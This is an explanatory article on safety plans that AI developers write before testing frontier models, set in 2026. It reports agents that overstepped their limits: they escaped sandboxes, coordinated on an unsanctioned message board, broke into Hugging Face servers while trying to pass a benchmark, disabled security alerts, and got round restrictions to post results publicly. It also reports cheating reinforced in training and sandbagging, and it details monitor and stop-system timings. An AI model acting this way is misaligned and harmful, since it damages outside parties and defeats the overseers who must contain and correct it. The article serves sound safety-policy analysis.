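# Safety plans that AI developers write before a system is tested

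## What is a safety plan written before testing?

A pre-test plan is a document that an AI developer finishes before it first tests a new model. In it, the developer states what harm the model might do during the tests, what protections will be in place, what would make the developer stop, and who has the authority to decide. The idea applies to frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability at the time, and so to the few companies that build them.

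AI developers long treated public release as the deadline for settling safety questions, because a model that nobody outside the company could use seemed unlikely to hurt anyone. That assumption has become less credible. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A month earlier, its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

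### From pre-training to release

Work on a new model starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusts it until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting model can continue a document, but it has not yet worked on tasks and has no tools to act with. Somebody could still steal it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gives theft and leaks as the reason for assessing risk before development, since a dangerous model can do harm even if its developer never meant to release it.

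Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding an answer in a set of files. A grader scores each attempt, and the developer's software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Each task needs an environment, often a computer where the model can run commands, with some files, a goal and a grading program. RL strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including risky shortcuts that nobody intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes it as common at the RL stage. The stage matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pre-training, including RL.

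Evaluation means testing what a model can do or tends to do, and either the developer or an outsider may run the tests. Good practice is to spread the tests out rather than wait until training ends. The UK government recommended testing older or similar models before training starts, then testing the new model at fixed checkpoints during training, extensively after training, and again at intervals after its public release.

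The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model for real work, often well before release. This can reveal problems that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for very long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and only then restored access for some staff.

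A company can release a model to different degrees. It can offer the model through its own servers and later withdraw it, or it can publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), after which nobody can withdraw it.

Companies differ in where they divide this sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists only three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Training, testing and some use of the model all happen during the research stage, in sandboxes (isolated computing environments).

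### Before deployment, or before testing?

Many safety promises hang on the word "pre-deployment", and the word usually means "before release". In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, a news report from May 2024, "pre-deployment testing" and "pre-release access" are two names for one arrangement, under which four developers had agreed to open their models to British government testers. (Three of the four had reportedly not yet done so.)

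If "deployment" means release, a company can meet a "before deployment" deadline by putting safeguards in place months after the model first ran a command. By then the model has been through RL and a long series of evaluations, and has perhaps worked alongside staff for weeks. If the model is never released, the deadline never arrives. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already built, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A rule that applied only at release would have required nothing of the company while that model was running.

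*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "deployment" more broadly, to cover both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain real-world tasks, so use by staff can count. It uses "development" to cover designing, training and fine-tuning a system, and applying safeguards to it. Neither definition mentions testing.

A pre-test safety plan should be ready before a model first acts on tasks with tools, whether or not the developer calls that exercise a test. An RL environment and an evaluation can pose the same containment problem, since both put a capable system with a goal on a computer, behind some barrier. They differ in how the developer uses the score, which changes the model in RL and goes into a report in an evaluation. OpenAI now treats the two alike in at least one respect. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over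 cyber risks* (2026), its monitoring requirement applies to all RL training and all evaluations that involve tools, for models above a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a 2026 incident in which one of the company's agents reached a public chatbot service while working on a training task. A plan finished after RL but before formal evaluations would have come too late to cover that incident.

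### Documents that resemble a pre-test plan

Companies already publish many safety documents, but these do not necessarily include a plan written before testing.

The best-known document is the safety framework, a company's standing policy on severe risks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with one. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which stronger protections become necessary. Nine cover when or how often to run evaluations, and eight include conditions for halting development. A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models while it is in force. It does not normally specify which machines a particular test run may touch or whom to contact if an alarm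 goes off at night, so a company with an excellent framework may still have no plan for that run.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. A safety case is written for the people who must accept or reject its conclusion, such as senior managers, auditors and perhaps a regulator. A safety plan consists of decisions, such as what will make the developer stop and who makes that call. The two can overlap heavily, because an honest argument that a test is safe has to describe the protections and the stopping rules.

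They overlap most in a set of guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the guidelines should not be taken as a description of finished practice. They cover RL training but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express noted. Within that scope, though, the process comes close to a pre-test plan. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, the training team must answer it, and each of the senior leaders who then review the case can veto the run.

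A developer publishes a system card with a model to report on the tests and safeguards that came before its release. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL-E 3 in October 2023. Readers can learn a lot from a system card about what happened during testing, but only after the testing is over.

| Document | When the developer writes it | What it covers | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-test plan | Before the model first runs in tests | One model and its coming runs: expected risks, protections, stopping conditions, who decides | The staff who run the tests, those who can stop them, possibly outside reviewers |
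| Safety framework | Once, with later revisions | Severe risks across all the company's frontier models | The public, governments, the company's own staff |
| Safety case | Before the decision it supports | The argument and evidence that one activity is acceptably safe in one setting | Decision-makers, auditors, sometimes regulators |
| System card | Around release | Results of past tests and the safeguards on the released model | The public, customers, researchers |

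### How the idea developed

The first political promises about frontier models were tied to release. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies promised red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, for all major public releases of new models. Corporate oversight also focused on release. OpenAI explained in October 2023 that the safety board it shared with Microsoft dealt with decisions to deploy a model, but not earlier decisions such as whether to train it.

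*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* moved the clock back. The British government published it on 27 October 2023, days before it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, as a menu of nine processes that companies might adopt. It was explicit that this was not government policy. Among the suggestions was a file that a developer would hand to the relevant government authority before training began. The UK government proposed that it could contain:

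- a high-level description of the model and its training data, and the most computing power the developer planned to use, with its location and supplier;
- evidence from smaller models that the full run would not pose unacceptably high risks;
- the risk assessments and protections, with an overall justification of why the run was safe enough to carry out;
- the dangerous capabilities that the developer predicted, and its plans for evaluations during and after training.

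During training, the developer would send updates at each evaluation checkpoint. These would cover any dangerous capabilities that had appeared, whether the developer had expected them, and changes in the outside world, such as new AI tools that the model could interact with. Elsewhere in the paper, officials advised companies to prepare to pause a training run if a model reached a risk threshold before the agreed protections were ready. Together, these proposals cover most of a pre-test plan: predicted risks, protections and a condition for stopping. The emphasis differs from that of 2026, because the security chapter deals mainly with protecting the model from attackers and much less with preventing the model from getting into other people's computers.

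Seven months later, on 21 May 2024, the UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and four more joined later. The commitments are voluntary. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies undertake to assess risks before deploying a model "and, as appropriate, before and during training". Because "as appropriate" applies only to the training assessments, a company could skip an assessment before training if it judged one inappropriate, but skipping the assessment before release would break the commitment.

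Other clauses are firmer. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to continue developing a model only if they judged that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below them. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop the model at all. They agreed to publish a safety framework, but the commitments did not include the British suggestion of a separate justification for each training run, which a government would see before the run started.

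### What remains in dispute

Even people who want a plan before testing disagree about how early the developer should write it. The British paper called for a plan before training. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) likewise argues for doing the risk-management work before the final training run. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply to reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later. By December, InfoCom reported, OpenAI's leaders were proposing that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set limit of capability, so the date would depend on the model. An early plan can change the design of a training run before anyone has paid for it. But the developer knows least at that point about what the model will be able to do, and this problem gets worse as a growing share of capability comes after pre-training. The obvious compromise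 is to write the plan early and revise it before each new stage, but this takes time that competing companies may not want to spend.

How much detail a plan should contain is just as unsettled. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' policies, found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every best practice its peers already use would score 54 per cent, three times the median. In 2023 the UK government asked for thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one, but it conceded that nobody could yet write a list of tests that would reliably catch every risk. Microsoft's framework, quoted by METR, relies on that limitation to defend qualitative thresholds,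 which leave room for judgement while the science is young. Such thresholds also let a company make the judgement that suits it, which is the reason for wanting detail.

Proposals differ on who should see the plan. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), which takes its title from the Seoul text, lists what a company could disclose before a run, either publicly or only to trusted partners: start and end dates, expected computing power, a description of the data, the expected level of capability, and how it will monitor the model during the run. The Seoul signatories promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, and each company decides for itself when those exceptions apply. In the British scheme, governments would get the full file and the public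 a summary. OpenAI's guidelines restrict access further. According to 卜, an internal oversight body and auditors can examine the safety case for a run, while the public is to receive the findings of an investigation after a serious incident.

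## Why plan before testing rather than before release?

### Danger inside the company

On 17 January 2025 METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a critique of safety policies built around tests before release. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, and METR described three ways this could happen. Cars, toys and medicines are tested before sale because their main risk is to the buyer. METR accepted that AI would fit the same pattern if most of the harm came from malicious users or mass adoption.

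Thieves could steal the model and use it for harm, and testing it before release does little to prevent this. METR added that training is harder to undo than use. A company can end the danger from use by taking the model off its public service or telling staff to stop using it. But the trained weights still exist, and without strong security somebody can steal them even if the company never runs the model again.

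Employees could also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. If staff work with it for months before the company tests it, the test comes too late to prevent misuse during that time. METR thought society would probably not want a handful of people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems.

Finally, the model could cause harm by pursuing goals nobody intended. METR's examples were sabotaging further AI research, copying its own weights off the company's computers, and winning human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR warned that a model could do such things even during training.

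METR preferred to compare AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments demand strict security long before anyone uses the technology. It wanted developers to forecast their next models' capabilities and avoid building any model that their protections could not handle. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asked for better protection of model weights, monitoring of internal use, published policies and stronger protection for whistleblowers. METR still considered tests before release probably necessary, but thought the other measures were more neglected.

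### The circularity problem

Testing a model earlier, which was METR's minimum demand, does not ensure that the model is adequately contained during the test. Developers run evaluations partly to find out which protections a model needs, and they get the results only after the test. Suppose a company plans to isolate a model strictly only if a test shows that it can break into computers. If the model has that ability, it could break into someone's computer during the test, and the company might first learn of this from the victim.

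Cybersecurity tests make this worse, because a product's normal protections would distort the results. A model that refuses to attack software will score low on a test of attacking software, however capable it is. OpenAI explained in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident* (2026) that it estimates a model's maximum ability by switching off its classifiers, the programs that block risky cyber activity in its products. It does this to learn what the models can do and determine the right safeguards for deployment, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model therefore runs with fewer safeguards than any customer would see, while its developer is still finding out what it can do.

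The ways out of this circular problem all involve deciding something before the test. A company can protect itself as if the model already had the ability in question. It can start with a weaker model and test progressively stronger ones, using each result to choose the protections for the next. Or it can rely on a forecast.

Some protections also have no effect on the score. An alarm that alerts the security team when an agent has left its sandbox does not make the agent any worse at finding software flaws. OpenAI's reason for removing safeguards is good for classifiers and refusals but much weaker for monitoring. The company already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many of its frontier training runs, but not on the evaluations that led to the July break-in. Writing a plan before testing would have given someone an occasion to ask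 why the monitors were not running.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises the surrounding computer systems while working on the same cybersecurity tasks. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. A developer that judges the risk of a test by how the finished product behaves could therefore greatly underestimate it.

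### The break-in at Hugging Face

In January 2025, METR argued mostly from reasoning and analogy. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence for the third danger it described, harmful action by the model itself, but much less for theft or misuse by insiders.

The most serious of them happened in July at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access and expected them to work independently.

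They got around both restrictions. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the board carried more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents took part in the attack. Some agents recognised that the activity was improper and kept out of it. Others ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

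The agents were trying to pass the test. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They had also read about the benchmark online and concluded that the grader would check how they had found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for material that might pass this check. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so this work did not improve their scores.

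METR had imagined sabotage and self-copying. A plan that looked only for such hostile aims could have missed what happened, which was a very persistent attempt to get a good mark. The case raises the mundane planning question of what an agent should do, and when the run should end, if a task may have no solution.

It also raises the question of who should have stopped the run, and when. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several chances to do so before the break-in.

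| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not realise how significant the communication was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
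| 4–7 July | Agent activity brought down a shared internal service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI revoked credentials, added restrictions and resumed the evaluations |
| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping runs and connected its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July |

On 27 June the alarm worked, and the people who investigated found the right run. Whatever rules they were following allowed the run to continue, and two weeks later the agents had gained access to another company's servers.

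There is independent evidence about how the agents behaved in the week of the attack, but the account of what staff knew in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises. They state that, except where they say otherwise, the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

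### Other incidents of 2026

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has reported a case of this kind. It said that its model Claude had hacked three companies, according to a headline carried by Constellation Research's *We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* (2026). A plan should describe how staff would notice that a model had reached a real organisation's systems.

Some incidents involved outside testers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks, according to another headline from Constellation Research. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said incidents involving the institute and the testing firm Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face break-in. An outside tester may control the machines while the developer knows more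 about the model, so the two need to agree beforehand on who watches the run, who can end it, and whom the tester should call.

*Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that OpenAI's agents also breached Australia's national health-care system. According to the Australian government, the company did not notify it until 84 days after the breach. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim on 20 July, the same day it made the connection, so victims may be told late because the breach was detected late. A plan can set a deadline for telling a victim, but the deadline can only run from when somebody notices the breach.

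The long-horizon model that OpenAI paused during internal use caused less damage, but it did something the company could not undo. OpenAI had told the model to post its results on a machine-learning benchmark only to the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked it, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries later cited it.

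No one was hurt, and the benchmark's participants got a useful idea from it. If the post had contained stolen passwords, closing it quickly would have been just as ineffective. A developer should therefore work out before a run which actions it could not reverse, and put its strongest barriers around those.

The same model also tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI concluded that monitoring individual actions was no longer enough, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session. The planning question is what the monitor covers, since a developer may have an alarm on every action and still miss their combined effect.

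### Would better monitoring have caught the July agents?

*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, describes the monitoring system the company had expanded since the summer. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitors switched on. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they could reach external services.

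OpenAI ran this check itself, and Diario TI's *Su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out that nobody has published an independent validation. The check also had the benefit of hindsight, because by August OpenAI had used its investigation's findings to improve the monitor's ability to spot the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. A monitor should do well on a case its designers have studied, but it may do worse on an escape that looks different.

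The replay also measured how quickly an alert would have come, but an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Staff had an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. I think this rule matters in its own right, because without it staff could have made the same decision even with an extra 30 hours of warning.

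A real incident in September offers somewhat better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had intended to isolate. Business Today reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. These figures also come from OpenAI, but this time the company did not know in advance what the monitors would have to find. The alert still came after the model had got out. Monitoring of this kind can shorten an escape, but a plan that relies on it has to account for how much an agent can do in 18 minutes.

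### Were these failures of execution?

Several security specialists see the July break-in as a fairly ordinary operational failure. In their view, OpenAI needed better engineering, which no document would have supplied. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) bases this argument on the design of the test environment. OpenAI had separated the agents from one another, but every agent could reach one shared component that had network access. Horatau writes that security engineers have struggled with leaky sandboxes for more than 30 years and now build them assuming they will eventually fail.

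In IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said that such a test belonged on machines with no internet connection. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, thought OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy with their evals". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, partly agrees. In the interview that *Media Monitor* summarises, he attributed the known escapes to one cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures, which the company has since dropped.

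The objection is stronger than its proponents make it sound, because OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it says it is now strengthening, and its staff still let the agents carry on. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company concedes early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It would be naive to think that a second document would have changed anything.

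A plan for this run could have helped in a more limited way. OpenAI had decided that these agents should have no open internet access and should work independently. A stopping rule would only have had to build on those two decisions. The run would stop if either restriction failed, and restart only after a named person who understood the failure approved. Nobody would have needed to foresee a message board or know about any particular software flaw. The rule would have applied on 27 June and again on 7 July, when evaluations resumed although the leaders in charge of the response had not understood what the agents' communication meant.

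OpenAI's remedies follow much the same logic. They include clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Staff might have ignored such a rule too, but it is easier for someone on call to misjudge an unfamiliar alert than to disregard a written instruction that covers it.

Some of what went wrong came from standing choices about how to run tests, rather than from slips. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relates that sources told Reuters OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system without monitoring by default. They also said the company often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Engineers who carried out these choices perfectly would still have been running unmonitored tests, so a review before the run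 is a natural place to question them.

Training contributed as well. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (the model did not act as its developer intended) as of security. When the company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both increased during the run. The training had reinforced the cheating. A better sandbox in July might have held the agents, but they would still have had the same habits. This is another reason to have the plan ready before RL begins.

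Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An OpenAI employee told TIME, in a remark repeated by The Decoder, that the company tries to patch every escape but cannot patch everything a creative AI can do. Chen's account of a single cluster has also become harder to sustain, because OpenAI published a report on the day of his interview about another escape, the first since it had taken preventive measures, and Anthropic's announcement concerns a different developer. Those who call these incidents failures of execution are probably right about many of the details, but two leading developers have now said that their models hacked other companies, so a plan should assume that more such cases will follow.

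### Failures that appear only in use

OpenAI draws a different lesson from its long-horizon model, arguing that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour because test conditions never perfectly match real use. If this is right, the list of expected risks in a pre-test plan will always be incomplete, and a developer might learn more from cautious trial use than from spending another month on the list.

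The claim about prediction is persuasive, since little in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there expected hundreds of agents to divide up the work of attacking another company. But it is a much weaker objection to planning itself. OpenAI says it could catch the long-horizon model's failures because access was limited, somebody was monitoring, and the company could pause. Someone had to make these arrangements before staff received the model. The arrangements worked even though nobody had predicted the particular failure, as a plan written with incomplete knowledge should.

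The argument also depends on a clear line between testing and use, but OpenAI's main example of what internal use revealed, the unauthorised GitHub post, happened during an internal evaluation. The July agents were also officially taking a test when they ran code on a real company's servers, and calling it a test did not make it less dangerous.

The objection still has some force, because developers do learn from failures. OpenAI found that when the long-horizon model improved on evaluations built from its own mistakes, it also behaved more safely in real use. The company then replayed a small set of the earlier cases under its new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all those they missed to be of low severity. Without the model's unexpected failures, the company would have had neither these evaluations nor the cases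 to replay.

The harm done in learning such lessons depends on how much a model can do before anyone understands its behaviour. OpenAI gave the long-horizon model to a limited group of staff under monitoring, and could withdraw it when problems appeared. But in July the company ran about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks with its product safeguards switched off and its reasoning monitors not running. Trial use can be a sensible way to find gaps in a plan, provided that the plan sets how many agents may run at first and who must review the results before that number increases.

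## How do protections during testing differ from later ones?

In a post on 18 November 2026, OpenAI described how its protections change as a model moves from research to use by its own staff and then to public release. It had rebuilt many of them since the July break-in, which led it to conclude that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain a highly capable model. The post is a useful main example because OpenAI runs all three stages and has reported failures in the first two.

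### Four layers of protection

OpenAI sorts its protections into four layers and assumes any of them may fail. If one does, the others should prevent the harm, limit it, or alert someone who can step in.

A well-aligned model does not attempt harmful or unauthorised actions, even when nothing would stop it. Sandboxing restricts what the model can reach, which limits the damage from anything it attempts, as long as the barrier holds. Blocking safeguards stop individual requests or actions while the rest of the work continues. For example, they might block a user's request for malicious code, or stop an agent from sending confidential files to an unapproved address. Monitoring tracks what the model does and alerts people or halts the work when something looks wrong, but it usually cannot prevent the first bad step.

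These layers depend on one another. Monitoring works best on a model that states its intentions, including any plan to cheat, in its written reasoning. OpenAI calls this property monitorability and measures it during training as well as before deployment. Training can damage it, because a model that a grader marks down for writing about cheating may learn to stop writing about it and carry on cheating. This is presumably why OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express reports, keep the model's reasoning hidden from automated graders.

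### From research to release

This table's columns are OpenAI's three stages. OpenAI's post is mainly about the choice of safeguard, but the other rows would look similar at most companies that build frontier models.

| | Training and testing | Internal deployment | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer knows about the model | Least: forecasts, results from earlier models, first test scores | Test results, and a growing record of real work | Most, although users will bring situations that no test contained |
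| Who is exposed | Nobody outside if containment holds; potentially anyone with a machine online if it fails | The company's staff, data and systems, and outsiders whom those systems can reach | Users, and people whom users might harm |
| Which safeguard carries the most weight | Containment, with monitoring behind it | Alignment and system-level controls, with live monitoring | Alignment and blocking safeguards, within limits that users may set |
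| Who can stop the activity | The developer's monitoring system, on-call staff and research leaders | The developer, or the employee who is using the model | The developer, if it hosts the model; the user, for one session; nobody, for every copy of a model with public weights |
| Whether a mistake can be undone | Usually, inside the sandbox; often not, once an action has reached the outside world | Partly: staff can restore files and revoke access, but cannot recall leaked data | Partly: the developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not the information it has already given out |

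A model's alignment is still changing while it is in training. RL repeatedly adjusts the model, so one that behaved well in last week's checks may since have learned a bad shortcut. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misbehaviour during RL training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

Tests cannot settle the matter either, because no developer can put a model into every situation it might meet, and models are getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows that somebody is checking. The tests were still useful, because models that did better in them tended to do better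 in real use. But if the result holds more widely, a model may be least careful during testing, when its developer has removed the most safeguards.

Containment requires much less knowledge of how the model will behave. OpenAI says this is why it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research, and it now thinks the responsible course is to train frontier models without live internet access. Monitoring is a backup in case containment fails, and it takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output.

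Developers loosen containment after testing partly because a tightly contained model is not very useful. A model can practise repairing software on an isolated machine, but an engineer gains little from an assistant that cannot open the company's code. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November post, OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model access to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The company then relies more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring. The model has not necessarily become more trustworthy since testing, so the safety review between the two stages has to establish that it has. Otherwise the company would give up containment without replacing it.

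OpenAI disclosed a case from its internal monitoring in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. OpenAI traces the problem to how the agent interpreted an ordinary instruction, and blocking access to the outside internet would not have changed that interpretation.

After release, customers become responsible for part of an AI system's containment. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on the user's own computer. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes cautious default settings that let the agent change most files in the project folder and read many others, but give it no network access. Users can loosen these limits. Even with the defaults in place, the agent could tamper with a program that the user later runs outside the sandbox, so OpenAI relies on training and alignment to govern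 how the agent uses its access.

### How fast a developer can stop a model

OpenAI uses one system to stop research jobs and separate systems to withdraw released models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the research system, a central service called Control Room that the company introduced in November. Researchers must link every job that involves agents to an approved safety case, and Control Room checks whether a job still has permission when the job requests output from a model. Once Control Room receives an order to stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room becomes unavailable, no job can get output. OpenAI put the check in the shared software that runs its models because researchers' own programs vary and change too much to be relied on for a critical protection.

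The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitor decides to stop the job. In August, OpenAI was aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. Responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could carry on for about an hour even if everyone followed the rules. The company's September guidelines would shorten this delay through a proposed alert that automatically pauses the affected run.

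Stopping research is also easier to justify than withdrawing a product. ITHome reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. That delay mainly affected OpenAI, whereas withdrawing a released model interrupts customers' work. A developer can therefore justify stopping a test on much weaker evidence than it would want before withdrawing a product.

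### The High and Critical rule

Until 2026, OpenAI's main written rule on when safeguards must be ready tied the deadline to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

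Each area has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases a danger that already exists, while one with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

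OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the framework, states that OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model that reaches High capability. For a model that reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must also have them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This makes sense if the main danger from a High model comes from its users, since most of them get access only at release. A Critical model could do unprecedented harm while still inside the laboratory.

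The full framework is somewhat stricter than the brief version. A High model also needs security controls during development, and one with High cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. That last requirement does not cover evaluations, so a team could follow the rule and still test such a model on hacking tasks without those safeguards.

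The framework had no finished standard for Critical models. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had no such models at the time and expected to revise the framework before building one.

### When nobody knows the level yet

The rule applies only after OpenAI has assigned a level, and OpenAI assigns levels largely on the basis of tests, so the same circular problem arises. The framework partly addresses this. It covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, as well as those that already have. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, staff start working on safeguards before any formal finding. OpenAI can also bring an unfinished model under the framework if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development.

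All of these provisions depend on a good forecast of the model's capabilities, and a safeguard that a developer has only started work on is far from ready. The formal report on a model's capabilities is due only before deployment, so if the forecast is too low, the model can go through months of reinforcement learning and evaluation with protections suited to a weaker model.

A model may be Critical even if its test scores are too low to show it. The framework treats any single measurement as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and in that case the framework allows OpenAI to use a cautious upper estimate.

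On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have Critical cyber capability. According to OpenAI, it didn't wait for certainty before imposing its strictest security requirements on all work with Astra and monitoring every use of the model with tools. Some training and evaluation met the new requirements and continued. A significant number of other jobs were still on hold on 18 August, until engineers could move them to better-protected systems.

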